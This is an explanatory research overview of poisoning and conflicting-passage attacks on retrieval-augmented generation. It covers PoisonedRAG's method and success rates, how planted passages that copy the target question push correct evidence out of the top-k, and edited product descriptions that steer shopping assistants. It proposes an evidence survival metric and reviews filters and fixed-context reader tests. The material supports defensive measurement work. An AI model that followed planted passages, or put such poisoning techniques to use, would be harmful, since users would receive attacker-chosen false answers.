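# Evidence survival and robustness to poisoned or conflicting passages in retrieval-augmented generation

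## How retrieved evidence reaches a language model, and how a corpus misleads it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that a search component fetches when the user asks, as well as what it learned in training. Developers like this approach because they can update the document collection without retraining the model, and because an answer can point to its source. Web-search assistants, customer-support bots and company search tools work this way. But anyone who can write into the collection can influence the answers. Some researchers plant false passages in a collection and measure what the system then answers. Others study collections whose sources simply contradict each other. Both groups want to know whether a correct passage in the collection reaches the model, and whether the model uses it.

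### From corpus to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), the technical report behind what became the standard attack test, includes a test question about who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" The one right answer is William Chatterton Dix, who wrote its words in 1865. A system's *corpus* is the collection of passages it can search. Suppose the corpus is Wikipedia and one of its passages names Dix. That passage is *correct evidence*, meaning a passage or set of passages that supports the right answer.

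Before any search, the system cuts its documents into short chunks. A cut in the wrong place can leave the carol's title in one chunk and Dix's name in the next, so that neither answers the question. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss on planted documents by comparing a whole document's similarity to the question with that of its best chunk. At the smallest chunk size they tried, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of 32% of the original score. The system chunks honest documents the same way, so correct evidence can suffer the same kind of loss.

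The *retriever* then scores every passage against the question. In the common design one encoder turns the question $Q$ into a vector, a second encoder (sometimes the same one) turns each passage $T$ into a vector, and the score is the similarity of the two:

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

The similarity is usually a dot product or a cosine. The retriever keeps only the $k$ best-scoring passages, called the *top-k*. With $k=5$ and a corpus of 2,681,468 passages, it drops 2,681,463. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true.

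This is where new passages can push old ones out. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter against planted passages, reports recall before and after an attack on Natural Questions (NQ), a widely used set of factual questions with a Wikipedia corpus. Recall at 5 is the share of correct passages that appear in the first five results. It was 0.18 on the clean corpus and zero on the poisoned one. Recall at 50 was 0.68 in both cases. So the attack deleted nothing: the correct passages were still within the first fifty results and had only slipped below the cut at five. (The starting value of 0.18 is low, which means this retriever missed most correct passages at that depth even without an attacker.)

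Many systems add a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list before the system shortens it again. Nie and colleagues note that rerankers favour coherent passages that state an answer outright, so this step can still drop a passage with a high retrieval score. That removes some planted text, but it may also remove a true passage that mentions Dix only in passing.

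After that, a filter may delete passages that look suspicious or off-topic, and a compressor may shorten the rest. The filter can remove the whole Dix passage, for instance because it disagrees with the other candidates, or the compressor can keep the passage but delete the clause that contains the name. The remaining passages go into the model's prompt and are called the *context*.

The *reader* is the language model that answers from the question and the context. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, its instructions were to answer briefly from the contexts and to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not there. At this last step, the reader can still fail to use the evidence, naming someone else even when the Dix passage is in the context. It can also answer correctly without any passage, using what it learned in training. Its accuracy with no retrieved passages is its *closed-book accuracy*.

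Not every system has all these parts. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into six stages, from raw sources to delivered response. The basic system in the PoisonedRAG experiments had only a corpus, a retriever and a reader.

### Four kinds of bad passage

Early work on retrieval mostly classified passages as relevant or irrelevant. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) argued that a relevant passage can still be false, and that existing models performed poorly when retrieved passages contradicted each other.

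An irrelevant passage's only fault is that it does not help answer the question. For the carol question, a passage about the history of the tune "Greensleeves" takes up space in the context but contradicts nothing. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts conflicts between search results into types, and it therefore does not count on-topic passages that leave the question unanswered as a source of conflict.

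Passages with honest errors are on topic but wrong. One example in that taxonomy is a source that gives the wrong release date for the fifth season of *Prison Break*. Outdated passages also belong here, although they were once right. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) describes search results in which articles from before a change support the answer "yes" and later ones support "no".

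Sources can also disagree without any of them being mistaken. *DRAGged into Conflicts* gives the example of whether fasting is good for people with diabetes, on which sources reach incompatible conclusions. A system that picks one side and deletes the other misreports the state of the evidence. Similarly, an ambiguous question can have more than one correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Michael Jordan's birth year, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A good answer gives both years and leaves out 1998, which comes from a document the experimenters falsified.

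A corpus can also contain planted, or *poisoned*, passages, which someone adds to make the system answer wrongly or fail. In the carol example, the planted passage credits the song to John Newton.

A *conflicting passage* is any passage that contradicts another passage or the reader's own knowledge, whether or not anyone meant harm. Most poisoned passages are therefore conflicting passages, but many conflicting passages are innocent, and the text alone often does not show which is which. Wang and colleagues made their misinformation documents by taking a real passage and swapping the correct name or date for a plausible wrong one, and an honest mistake would look the same. Honest errors occur haphazardly, whereas an attacker chooses the question, words the passage to fit it, and decides how many to plant, so it is no longer safe to assume that most sources are right. Defenses against false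 passages can also remove legitimate ones. A filter that deletes whatever the majority contradicts will catch a lone false date, but it will also delete the one passage about Professor Jordan.

### What the usual attacker can do

The usual attacker adds passages to the corpus. Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 attack papers and found that 42 mainly work by planting content before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly work on the corpus itself. The *poison budget* is the number of poisoned passages planted per targeted question. In *PoisonedRAG*, the peer-reviewed version of the technical report, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) say an attacker could plant passages by editing Wikipedia pages, publishing web pages that a crawler will collect, or adding a document to a company's internal store as an insider. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's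 documents, and note that their own attack needs only a handful of short texts.

This attacker cannot change the user's question, the retriever or the reader, and cannot read or edit the passages already in the corpus. Zou and colleagues consider a black-box version, in which the attacker knows nothing about the retriever's parameters, and a white-box version, in which the attacker has them, as with a publicly released retriever. Definitions vary slightly between papers. Nie and colleagues, for instance, also let the attacker modify a limited number of existing documents.

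The ban on editing matters a great deal for measurement. If the attacker can only add, the Dix passage is still in the corpus after the attack, word for word. A wrong answer then means either that other passages kept it out of the context or that it got there and the reader went with something else. (Or, of course, that the system would have failed on that question anyway.)

### PoisonedRAG and the standard test

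Zou and colleagues describe theirs as the first attack of this kind on RAG. The attacker picks $M$ questions $Q_i$ and a wrong answer $R_i$ for each, and adds a set of texts $\Gamma$ to the corpus $D$ so as to maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\, E(Q_i;\, D\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\right]$$

where $E(Q_i; D\cup\Gamma)$ is the top-k that the retriever returns from the enlarged corpus, and the bracket counts 1 when the reader gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. From this they derive two conditions on each planted text. The *retrieval condition* is that the text must be among the top-k for its question, because otherwise it has no influence at all. The *generation condition* is that the reader should give the attacker's answer when this text is the only passage in its context.

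In their comparisons, texts that met only one of the two conditions were less effective than texts that met both. On NQ, texts that the retriever always returned but that asserted no false answer produced the attacker's answer on 3% of questions. Texts that made the false claim but were not designed to be retrieved filled 48% of the top-five places and produced the attacker's answer on 69% of questions. Texts designed to meet both conditions did so on 97%.

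The set-up has become a template. For each of three datasets the experimenters drew 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each and checked it by hand. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever passed its top five straight to the reader. Because the passages went into the corpus and the whole system ran, this is an *end-to-end test*. These are the black-box results with PaLM 2, the default reader:

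| Dataset | Passages in corpus | Right answers without attack | Places in the top five that planted texts took | Attacker's answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 91% |

The last column ranged from 88% to 99% across all eight readers, which included GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. A large corpus offered little protection, and the attack still worked on 94% to 100% of questions with 21 million Wikipedia passages. This makes sense because a planted text only has to outscore the few passages nearest to its own question. Among 1,000 untargeted questions, planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

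The fourth column shows that on NQ the five planted texts took 96% of the five available places, leaving on average a fifth of one place for everything else in the corpus. The well-known 97% figure therefore mostly measures what a reader does when it sees almost only planted texts. It provides little evidence about how a reader weighs true passages against false ones.

In a more informative experiment in the technical report, Zou and colleagues directly set how many of the five passages were planted. This is a *fixed-context test*, in which the experimenter bypasses retrieval and chooses the passages given to the reader. On NQ, the attacker's answer appeared on 48% of questions with one planted text, then on 76%, 84%, 90% and 100% as the number rose to five. In the test with one planted text, the attacker did not write the other four passages, but in some cases those may have held no correct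 evidence either.

All of these readers have since been superseded, so the headline figures should not be applied to current systems. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested PoisonedRAG against the much newer GPT-5.5 with one planted text per question and measured success rates of 46% on NQ, 46% on HotpotQA and 30% on MS-MARCO. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) used a judge model to assess 100 undefended answers on NQ. With one planted passage, the judge found that 42 answers endorsed the attacker's claim and gave no clear verdict on another 11. With five, those counts rose to 59 and 25. These papers use different readers, question filters and scoring rules, so their numbers do not establish a clear trend, but they suggest that the attack is weaker against newer models and still works.

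### Attack success rate

The last column of the table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues score it by substring matching, so an attack succeeds if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. This method is occasionally wrong. It counted an attack as successful when GPT-4 replied that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. It also missed an answer of "two" where the attacker wanted "2". For GPT-4 on NQ, the rate was 97% by substring matching and 92% by human checking. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that the usual definition counts a refusal as a failed attack, a convention that has also been criticized.

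There is a more basic gap. Imagine two systems, each facing ten attacked questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer, correct passage missing from the context | 6 | 0 |
| Attacker's answer, correct passage present in the context | 0 | 6 |
| Any other answer | 4 | 4 |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 60% |

Systems A and B both have an attack success rate of 60%, but for different reasons. System A's retriever never delivered the evidence, so a better reader would help only by answering from memory or declining to answer. System B's retriever delivered the evidence every time, but its reader chose the false passage, so a better retriever would help only if it also removed the poison.

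The same distinction applies to failed attacks. On the carol question, GPT-4 answered correctly because the context included a clean passage naming Dix. In another failure from the technical report, GPT-3.5 correctly named the CH3COO- ion as "acetate", although the top five passages may all have been planted. One of the planted texts mentioned the real name in a passage meant to replace it. Both cases count as failed attacks, but only the first shows that correct evidence from the clean corpus reached the model.

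Researchers disagree about where to measure instead. Some measure at retrieval, because a reader cannot use evidence it never receives, and *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) therefore stops at that stage. Others, following Hong and colleagues, test whether the reader can tell true from false when the passages it receives conflict. A third group measures only the final answer, and *Prevented is Not Protected* uses a judge to check each answer for the attacker's claim, the correct answer and abstention. The strictest view requires a proven bound on how much a given number of poisoned passages can affect the answer, which is the approach of a defence called RobustRAG.

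## The view that robustness is decided at retrieval

A passage can inform or mislead the reader only if it enters the context, so on this view robustness should be tested by comparing the passages given to the reader before and after an attack. Sung, Zhou and colleagues do this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*.

Later stages also cannot recover evidence that retrieval missed. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026) describes a case with no attacker, in which financial passages that look right but do not fit the question crowd the correct one out of the context. Its remedy reorders a fixed list of 100 candidates. Reordering corrected 53 of 80 failures in which the list contained the right passage but ranked it too low, but it did not help with any of the 147 questions for which the list contained nothing relevant.

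Some evidence suggests that reading is the smaller problem when nobody is attacking. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two related facts among about 10,000 characters of unrelated ones. Every frontier model they tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98% of trials. On questions about a collection of 609 news articles, they found that the retriever, not the reader, limited performance at realistic values of $k$. But the news result comes from a pilot of 50 questions, and in the hidden-fact test they kept the unrelated facts from resembling the real ones. Neither result shows how a reader handles a passage written to mislead it.

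### Evidence survival rate

The *evidence survival rate* starts from the questions whose correct evidence reaches the context with a clean corpus, and gives the share for which it still does with a poisoned one. Write $D$ for the clean corpus and $A$ for the planted passages, and let $H_q(D)$ be 1 if the context for question $q$ contains correct evidence and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{evidence survival rate} = \frac{\sum_q H_q(D)\,H_q(D\cup A)}{\sum_q H_q(D)}$$

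"Evidence survival" has no agreed definition, so the one used here is a working definition. Verma, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, use the phrase in work on noisy searches, where no attacker is involved and the danger is that the system prunes sparse evidence. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, asks whether the answer survives when a system packs retrieved text into a limited prompt. In *TRIS*, the survivors are planted passages that get past a filter, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

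*Evidence availability* is the share of all questions with correct evidence among the passages kept. Suppose a retriever finds evidence for 8 of 10 questions on the clean corpus and for 6 of the same 8 after an attack, and never finds any for the other 2. Availability after the attack is 60% (6 of 10), and survival is 75% (6 of 8). Availability is lower because it also counts the 2 questions the retriever missed before the attack. But a survival rate means little without the clean availability, because a retriever that finds evidence for only 1 question in 10 on the clean corpus and keeps it after the attack has 100% survival.

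Recall at $k$ falls when one of a question's four equivalent passages drops out of the top $k$, even though the reader still receives the other three. Another common measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), weights passages nearer the top more heavily. If a question has only one relevant passage, at rank $r$, its nDCG is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 at rank 1 and 0.36 at rank 6. If five planted passages push the correct one from first to sixth place in a context of ten, nDCG falls by 64%, but the reader still receives the correct passage.

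The count should come from the text the reader model gets after every shortening step. Bala took multi-document questions for which the retriever had put all the needed documents in its top five, then packed the text into a budget of 160 tokens (roughly, word pieces). In 27% of those runs, the packed text no longer contained the answer, though Bala notes that a minority of these were paraphrases, not losses. The reader model's answer was an exact match in 50% of the runs that kept the answer and 11% of those that lost it.

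Bala's check looks for the answer as a string of words, which is riskier under attack because a planted passage can also contain the right answer, as in the "acetate" case above. A survival count should track the correct passage itself, then check that it still contains the relevant sentence.

### Questions that need several passages

For the carol question, any passage that names Dix is enough, so $H_q$ is 1 if the context contains at least one. A question about where the carol's author was born may need two passages, one that names Dix and one that gives his birthplace, so $H_q$ should be 1 only if the context contains both. In general, the experimenter lists the sets of passages that would each be enough to answer the question, and $H_q$ is 1 if the context contains at least one complete set.

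If an experimenter counts a question that needs more than one passage as safe whenever one of them remains, the survival rate will be too high. Banerjee and colleagues found that similarity search retrieves some relevant chunk far more reliably than all the chunks a question requires. The birthplace question shows why, since it does not mention Dix and so has little in common with a passage about Dix's early life. An attacker also needs to push out only one of the two passages.

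### How planted passages push evidence out

Suppose the correct passage has rank $r$ on the clean corpus, and $m$ planted passages outscore it on this question. Its new rank is $r+m$, so it survives if

$$r + m \le k$$

With $k=5$ and five planted passages on top, even the passage that used to rank first falls to sixth, so no evidence survives. With $k=10$, evidence at clean ranks 1 to 5 survives at ranks 6 to 10, while evidence at clean ranks 6 to 10 drops out. The *TRIS* recall figures in the previous section, which come from an attack with five planted texts per question, fit this pattern. When a question needs several passages, its evidence survives only if the lowest-ranked one is still retrieved. With $k=10$ and $m=5$, needed passages at clean ranks 2 and 7 move to 7 and 12, so the second is lost and the evidence is incomplete.

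If $m$ is the same for every question, and clean passages keep their order, a developer can work out the survival rate without planting anything. Let $a(j)$ be the evidence availability in the first $j$ results on the clean corpus. Then

$$\text{evidence survival rate} = \frac{a(k-m)}{a(k)}$$

A longer context therefore protects evidence only to the extent that the retriever already ranks it near the top.

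The number $m$ can be smaller than the poison budget, since some planted passages may rank below the evidence. It is even less closely related to the share of the corpus that is poisoned. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that with poisoning at 10% on Natural Questions, a vector-based retriever's recall at 5 fell only from 0.282 to 0.259. Sung and colleagues cut nDCG by more than half with planted documents amounting to 0.10% of a corpus, because they had written all of them for the question under test.

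The score a passage needs to be retrieved also varies by query. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) compares the score of the best planted passage for a query with the score needed to enter that query's top five. This comparison correctly predicted what the retriever returned for all 80 held-out queries. The retriever returned planted passages for 75% to 100% of the queries they were written for, 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated queries.

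### A stress test of the retrieval step

Sung and colleagues used 623 queries from two public test collections. SciFact has 300 scientific claims and 5,183 documents, and NFCorpus has 323 health and nutrition queries and 3,633 documents. They kept the top ten results and compared three retrievers. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compresses word counts into 64-dimensional vectors, so a document can match a query without sharing its exact words. The third, Hybrid, merges the BM25 and LSA rankings.

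Each planted document contained the query, usually followed by text from a benchmark of hidden instructions. The budget was one, three or five documents per query. In the isolated condition, the only planted documents in the corpus were those aimed at the query being tested, so a budget of five came to 0.10% of SciFact or 0.14% of NFCorpus. In the corpus-wide condition, the corpus contained the documents aimed at all the queries. With a budget of five, that meant 1,500 planted documents in SciFact (22.45% of the enlarged corpus) and 1,615 in NFCorpus (30.77%).

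The table gives their results for a budget of five. Evidence counts as available if the top ten include at least one document labeled relevant in the collection. The survival columns show availability after the attack divided by availability before it.

| Collection and retriever | Availability, clean | Availability, isolated | Availability, corpus-wide | Survival, isolated | Survival, corpus-wide | Fall in nDCG, isolated |
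|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.550 | 92.5% | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| SciFact, LSA | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.257 | 81.0% | 56.7% | 59.7% |
| SciFact, Hybrid | 0.663 | 0.547 | 0.410 | 82.5% | 61.8% | 60.6% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.548 | 91.3% | 80.8% | 41.2% |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 0.563 | 0.498 | 0.328 | 88.5% | 58.3% | 40.7% |
| NFCorpus, Hybrid | 0.622 | 0.551 | 0.520 | 88.6% | 83.6% | 40.2% |

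In the first row, nDCG falls by 61.5%, but 92.5% of the queries that had evidence still have it (0.740/0.800). The five planted documents took five of the ten places for every query, so most of the evidence moved down several ranks but stayed in the list. Someone who read only the nDCG column would wrongly conclude that the attack had removed most of the evidence.

The 92.5% survival rate also depends on a favorable setting, $k=10$. If all five planted documents ranked above the evidence, the displacement formula implies that 92.5% is the share of evidence that was in the top five before the documents were planted. In that case, a system that kept only five passages would have had a survival rate of zero with the same documents and scores.

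In the corpus-wide condition, survival on the same row drops to 68.8% (0.550/0.800). The budget per query is still five, but documents written for other queries now compete too. For LSA on NFCorpus, planted documents filled an average of 7.23 of the ten places. *Poison exposure*, the share of questions with at least one poisoned passage among those kept, was 96.6% there, or 80.5% counting only documents aimed at the query itself. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, by contrast, planted texts rarely appeared for untargeted questions. Those corpora held millions of passages on a wide range of subjects, whereas SciFact and NFCorpus are small and specialised.

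A larger budget can reduce evidence survival without changing exposure. With Hybrid on SciFact, exposure was 100% whether the attack planted one, three or five documents per query, but evidence survival fell from 97.6% with one to 89.4% with three and 82.5% with five. This decline is expected because a single planted document can push out only evidence ranked tenth, while additional ones can also push out evidence ranked higher.

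### When the shortcut is exact

The survival rates in the table are calculated from two averages, whereas the definition requires a record of each question. For BM25 and LSA, both methods give the same result, apart from rounding. Sung and colleagues froze everything these retrievers learn from the corpus, such as word frequencies and average document length, before planting any documents, so every clean document kept its score. A planted document could therefore push clean ones down the ranking but never lift one up. Every query with evidence after the attack also had it before, so $H_q(D)\,H_q(D\cup A)$ equals $H_q(D\cup A)$, and the formula reduces to availability after the attack divided by availability before it.

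Hybrid does not work this way, because it scores a document by its ranks in the other two lists:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{LSA}}(d)}$$

A document ranked 1st by BM25 and 40th by LSA scores 0.0264, just behind a document ranked 15th by both, which scores 0.0267. If five planted documents enter the LSA list above both of them but rank below both in BM25, the scores become 0.0259 and 0.0258, and the first document moves ahead. If that document is the correct one, the attack has helped it. Some queries could therefore gain evidence while others lose it, and these changes would partly cancel in the averages. The Hybrid figures in the table are upper bounds on survival.

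The same caution applies to a BM25 index that updates its word frequencies as documents arrive, and to any reranker that compares candidates with each other. For those systems, the experimenter has to save the context for each question in both conditions.

### Four possible states

Sung and colleagues also sorted the attacked queries by whether the top ten held evidence and whether it held poison. These are the shares for Hybrid in the isolated condition with a budget of five:

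| | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and poison | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Evidence, no poison | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Poison, no evidence | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Neither | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Hardly any queries end up with evidence and no poison. The paper calls the share that do "safe retrieval reliability", and on SciFact it falls from 66.3% to zero. The paper rightly warns against reading this share as the chance that the system answers correctly, because more than half of the queries still have evidence.

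The third row also includes retrieval failures that occur without the attack. On SciFact, 45.3% of queries have poison and no evidence, but Hybrid already failed to find evidence for 33.7% of queries on the clean corpus. Comparing the averages attributes only 11.6 of the 45.3 points to the attack. The four-state table describes what a reader would face, while the survival rate isolates the attack's effect.

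### What the attacker has to know about the question

All the results so far assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the query. That assumption is common. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) finds that every question-targeted attack that releases its planted passages as text copies the whole question into them verbatim. In one independent run of PoisonedRAG, all 500 passages contained the full target question. Real users phrase the same question in many ways, so an attacker would often have to guess the wording.

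To test this, Sung and colleagues wrote planted documents that contained only two or four terms from the query, chosen at random after removing common words. On NFCorpus, two terms gave 84.8% exposure, but its queries have only 2.48 usable terms on average, and for 57.6% of them two terms are the whole query.

SciFact's longer queries are a fairer test. On the 162 queries with at least eight usable terms, disclosing two random terms revealed 19.9% of the terms on average and gave 39.5% exposure. Disclosing four revealed 39.7% and gave 89.5% exposure. Partial knowledge of the query is therefore often enough to get a document into the top ten. How much evidence that document pushes out is less clear, because a document in tenth place displaces very little.

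The same experiments tested whether the appended text affected rankings. For BM25 it had almost no effect, and the query wording accounted for nearly all of the effect on rankings. For LSA and Hybrid on NFCorpus, the appended text changed the rankings noticeably. Harmless text from the corpus also changed them, so the effect is not specific to malicious content.

BM25 and LSA are old methods, and most current systems use neural encoders, so the isolated test was repeated with BGE-small, a small pretrained neural encoder. Documents containing just the query reached the top ten for every query in both collections. nDCG fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus. Evidence availability was not reported for this retriever, so the survival rate cannot be calculated from these figures. As the BM25 row shows, nDCG can fall this much while most of the evidence survives.

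### The cost of filtering on overlap

Planted documents that repeat the query are easy to recognise, so they could be filtered out. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that measures how much of the query's vocabulary a document contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects any document that scores above a threshold. The filter works down a list of 50 candidates until ten have passed.

At a threshold of 95%, the filter removed every document containing the full query. Clean nDCG fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. The drop was probably larger on NFCorpus because its queries are short. If a query has only two usable words, any good document on the subject is likely to contain both.

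The filter works poorly against an attacker who uses fewer words. At the same 95% threshold, documents with four query terms still reached 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut those rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but clean nDCG fell to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search close to useless. No threshold worked well on both collections.

They also tried maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that reorders results to reduce repetition. It moved some evidence up the list, raising nDCG under attack from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, but it did not keep the planted documents out, and exposure stayed at 100% and 91.0%.

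### The attacker's text has to survive too

An attack, like evidence, has to pass every stage to have an effect. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, studied attacks on shopping assistants in which a seller edits a product's description to get the assistant to recommend it. Earlier researchers had used fixed-context tests, placing the edited description directly in the reader's context. Yin and colleagues ran the same seven attacks end to end on an Amazon product-search collection. They put each edited description back into the corpus and rebuilt the index. A retriever then chose ten products, a reranker cut them to five, and the reader recommended three.

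The attacks targeted products that had ranked 10th or 6th before the edit. After the edit, 79.9% of the products from rank 10 and 88.5% of those from rank 6 were still in the retriever's top ten. These are survival rates in the same sense as before, but for the attacker's text. The rest dropped out of the top ten because the edit made the description a worse match for the query.

The averages hide large differences between types of attack. These figures are for products at rank 10, averaged over the attacks of each type and over two retrievers:

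| Type of attack | Still in top ten after retrieval | In the reader's five | Recommended, fixed-context test | Recommended, end-to-end test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command added to the text | 59.3% | 20.5% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Text that a language model refined by trial and error | 91.8% | 57.3% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| Token strings found by gradient search | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The fixed command lost about two-thirds of its success when the test included retrieval. One of the model-written attacks did better end to end than in the fixed-context test (53.5% against 49.5%), because its text tends to repeat the query and the retriever ranks such text higher. Retrieval therefore removes text that strays from the query, whether or not it is an attack.

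On average, reranking helped the attacker. In a fixed-context test, adding a reranker raised attack success by 16.5 percentage points because it moved edited products up the list. Cutting the list from ten items to five then lowered success by 4.6 points. Experiments that omit the reranker may therefore underestimate an attack, although those that omit the retriever will usually overestimate it.

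Yin and colleagues say the gradient-based attacks collapse below 2% end to end, and their results put each of the three at 2% or less. But each was already at 2.5% or less in the fixed-context test with a reranker, and about three-quarters of these edited descriptions got through retrieval. The reranker stopped them, so these attacks are poor evidence that retrieval protects against poisoning.

The 80% figure also does not apply to attackers who add passages. A seller who edits a listing can lose its existing rank, but an attacker who writes a new passage has no rank to lose and can tailor the passage to the question. All these results come from product search and one model, Qwen3-8B, which served as both reranker and reader.

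### Does a higher rank mean more harm?

If robustness is decided at retrieval, changes that push planted passages down the ranking should also reduce wrong answers. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested a RAG system under all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of $k$, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, four chunking settings and two readers, and estimated the average effect of each factor by regression.

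When the databases changed, attack success rose and fell with the rank of the best planted passage. Adding a second database pushed that passage down by 1.69 places on average and lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 percentage points. Poisoning the second database as well moved the passage back up by 1.58 places and raised attack success by 6.2 points. The choice of retriever had a larger effect. Compared with BM25, a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered poison exposure by 17.0 points and attack success by 14.3, and a neural encoder lowered them by 4.0 and 7.3 points.

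Raising $k$ from 2 to 5 increased poison exposure by 9.2 points. A larger $k$ can keep correct evidence from being displaced, but it can also admit planted text. Chunk size and overlap made little difference within the narrow range tested.

These results support the retrieval view, with two reservations. First, Pereira and colleagues did not regress harm on rank. They show that certain settings change both, but not that a planted passage does more damage in first place than in third. Second, the largest single effect on attack success came from switching the reader from Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b, which raised it by 16.9 points, more than any change of retriever did.

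### Incomplete labels and unused evidence

All of these survival figures depend on labels marking which passages are correct, and nobody has read millions of passages for every question. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their collections are incomplete. If an attack pushes the labelled passage out of the top ten but an unlabelled passage with the same fact remains, the evidence is counted as lost even though it survived, and the survival figure is too low.

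Counting any relevant document as evidence can also make survival look too high. On NFCorpus, BM25 found at least one relevant document for 67.8% of queries but only 14.6% of the relevant documents overall, so a typical query must have many relevant documents. These are relevant to the topic, but they may not all support a particular answer.

An experimenter can limit both problems by reading a sample of the contexts that seem to have lost their evidence and a sample of those that seem to have kept it. Comparing the same questions with and without the attack also helps, because some labelling errors affect both conditions equally. The comparison does not remove all labelling errors, since the attack changes which passages are near the retrieval cutoff.

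The stronger objection is that a passage can be in the context without affecting the answer. Sung and colleagues state that their exposure figures are not attack success rates, and for the same reason, a survival rate does not measure accuracy. In the main experiment of *TRIS*, which retrieved fifty passages per question, the attack did not change recall at 50 on Natural Questions, but accuracy fell from 76% to 33%.

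## The view that robustness lies in how the model reads conflicting passages

Most of the damage in the *TRIS* experiment must have happened after retrieval, so a test of retrieval alone would have missed it. Researchers who hold the reading view therefore put passages they have chosen directly into the prompt and examine how the reader model uses them.

Proponents of this view favor a fixed-context test because it removes luck in retrieval. In an end-to-end test, some attacks fail because the planted passage never reaches the context, so those failures don't measure the reader's robustness. When every context contains the false passage, the reader can answer correctly only by using what it learned in training or by relying on another passage. In practice, readers also have to cope with bad passages because a perfect retriever remains out of reach, as Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025)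 point out in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*.

### Four conditions for the same question

If a reader sees a false passage and answers wrongly, the passage may not be the cause, because the reader might have failed anyway. To find out, the experimenter asks the same question under four conditions. For the carol question, they could look like this:

| Condition | Passage in the context | What the answer shows |
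|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Whether the reader can answer from training alone |
| Clean | One that names Dix | Whether the reader can use correct evidence |
| Irrelevant | One about the tune "Greensleeves" | Whether the reader falls back on its own knowledge when the context is no help |
| Corrupted | One that credits John Newton | Whether false text changes the answer |

Suppose a reader answers "Dix" in the first three conditions and "Newton" in the fourth. The false passage has replaced an answer the reader already had. A second reader fails in the closed-book and irrelevant conditions, but answers "Dix" with the clean passage and "Newton" with the false one. It had no earlier answer to replace and copied the answer from whichever passage it received. Both readers give the same answers in the clean and corrupted runs, so those runs alone cannot distinguish them.

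Swapping the Dix passage for the Newton passage both removes the truth and adds a falsehood. Only the irrelevant condition shows the effect of removing the truth alone.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, ran all four conditions on a small system, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that received three passages per question. The 37 distinct questions concerned well-known facts, and the passages came mostly from a fact-checking dataset called FEVER. These are the three conditions without false text, with 147 runs each:

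| Context | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 83.7% | 0% |
| Clean | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 0% | 100% |

The reader scored about six points higher with no passages than with clean ones, a difference of nine runs. "Clean" meant that the passages were unaltered, but they did not always contain the answer. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the reader correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones. Fasolino found eight such questions, all cases where the retriever had missed the evidence. A stricter clean condition would include only contexts that contain correct evidence.

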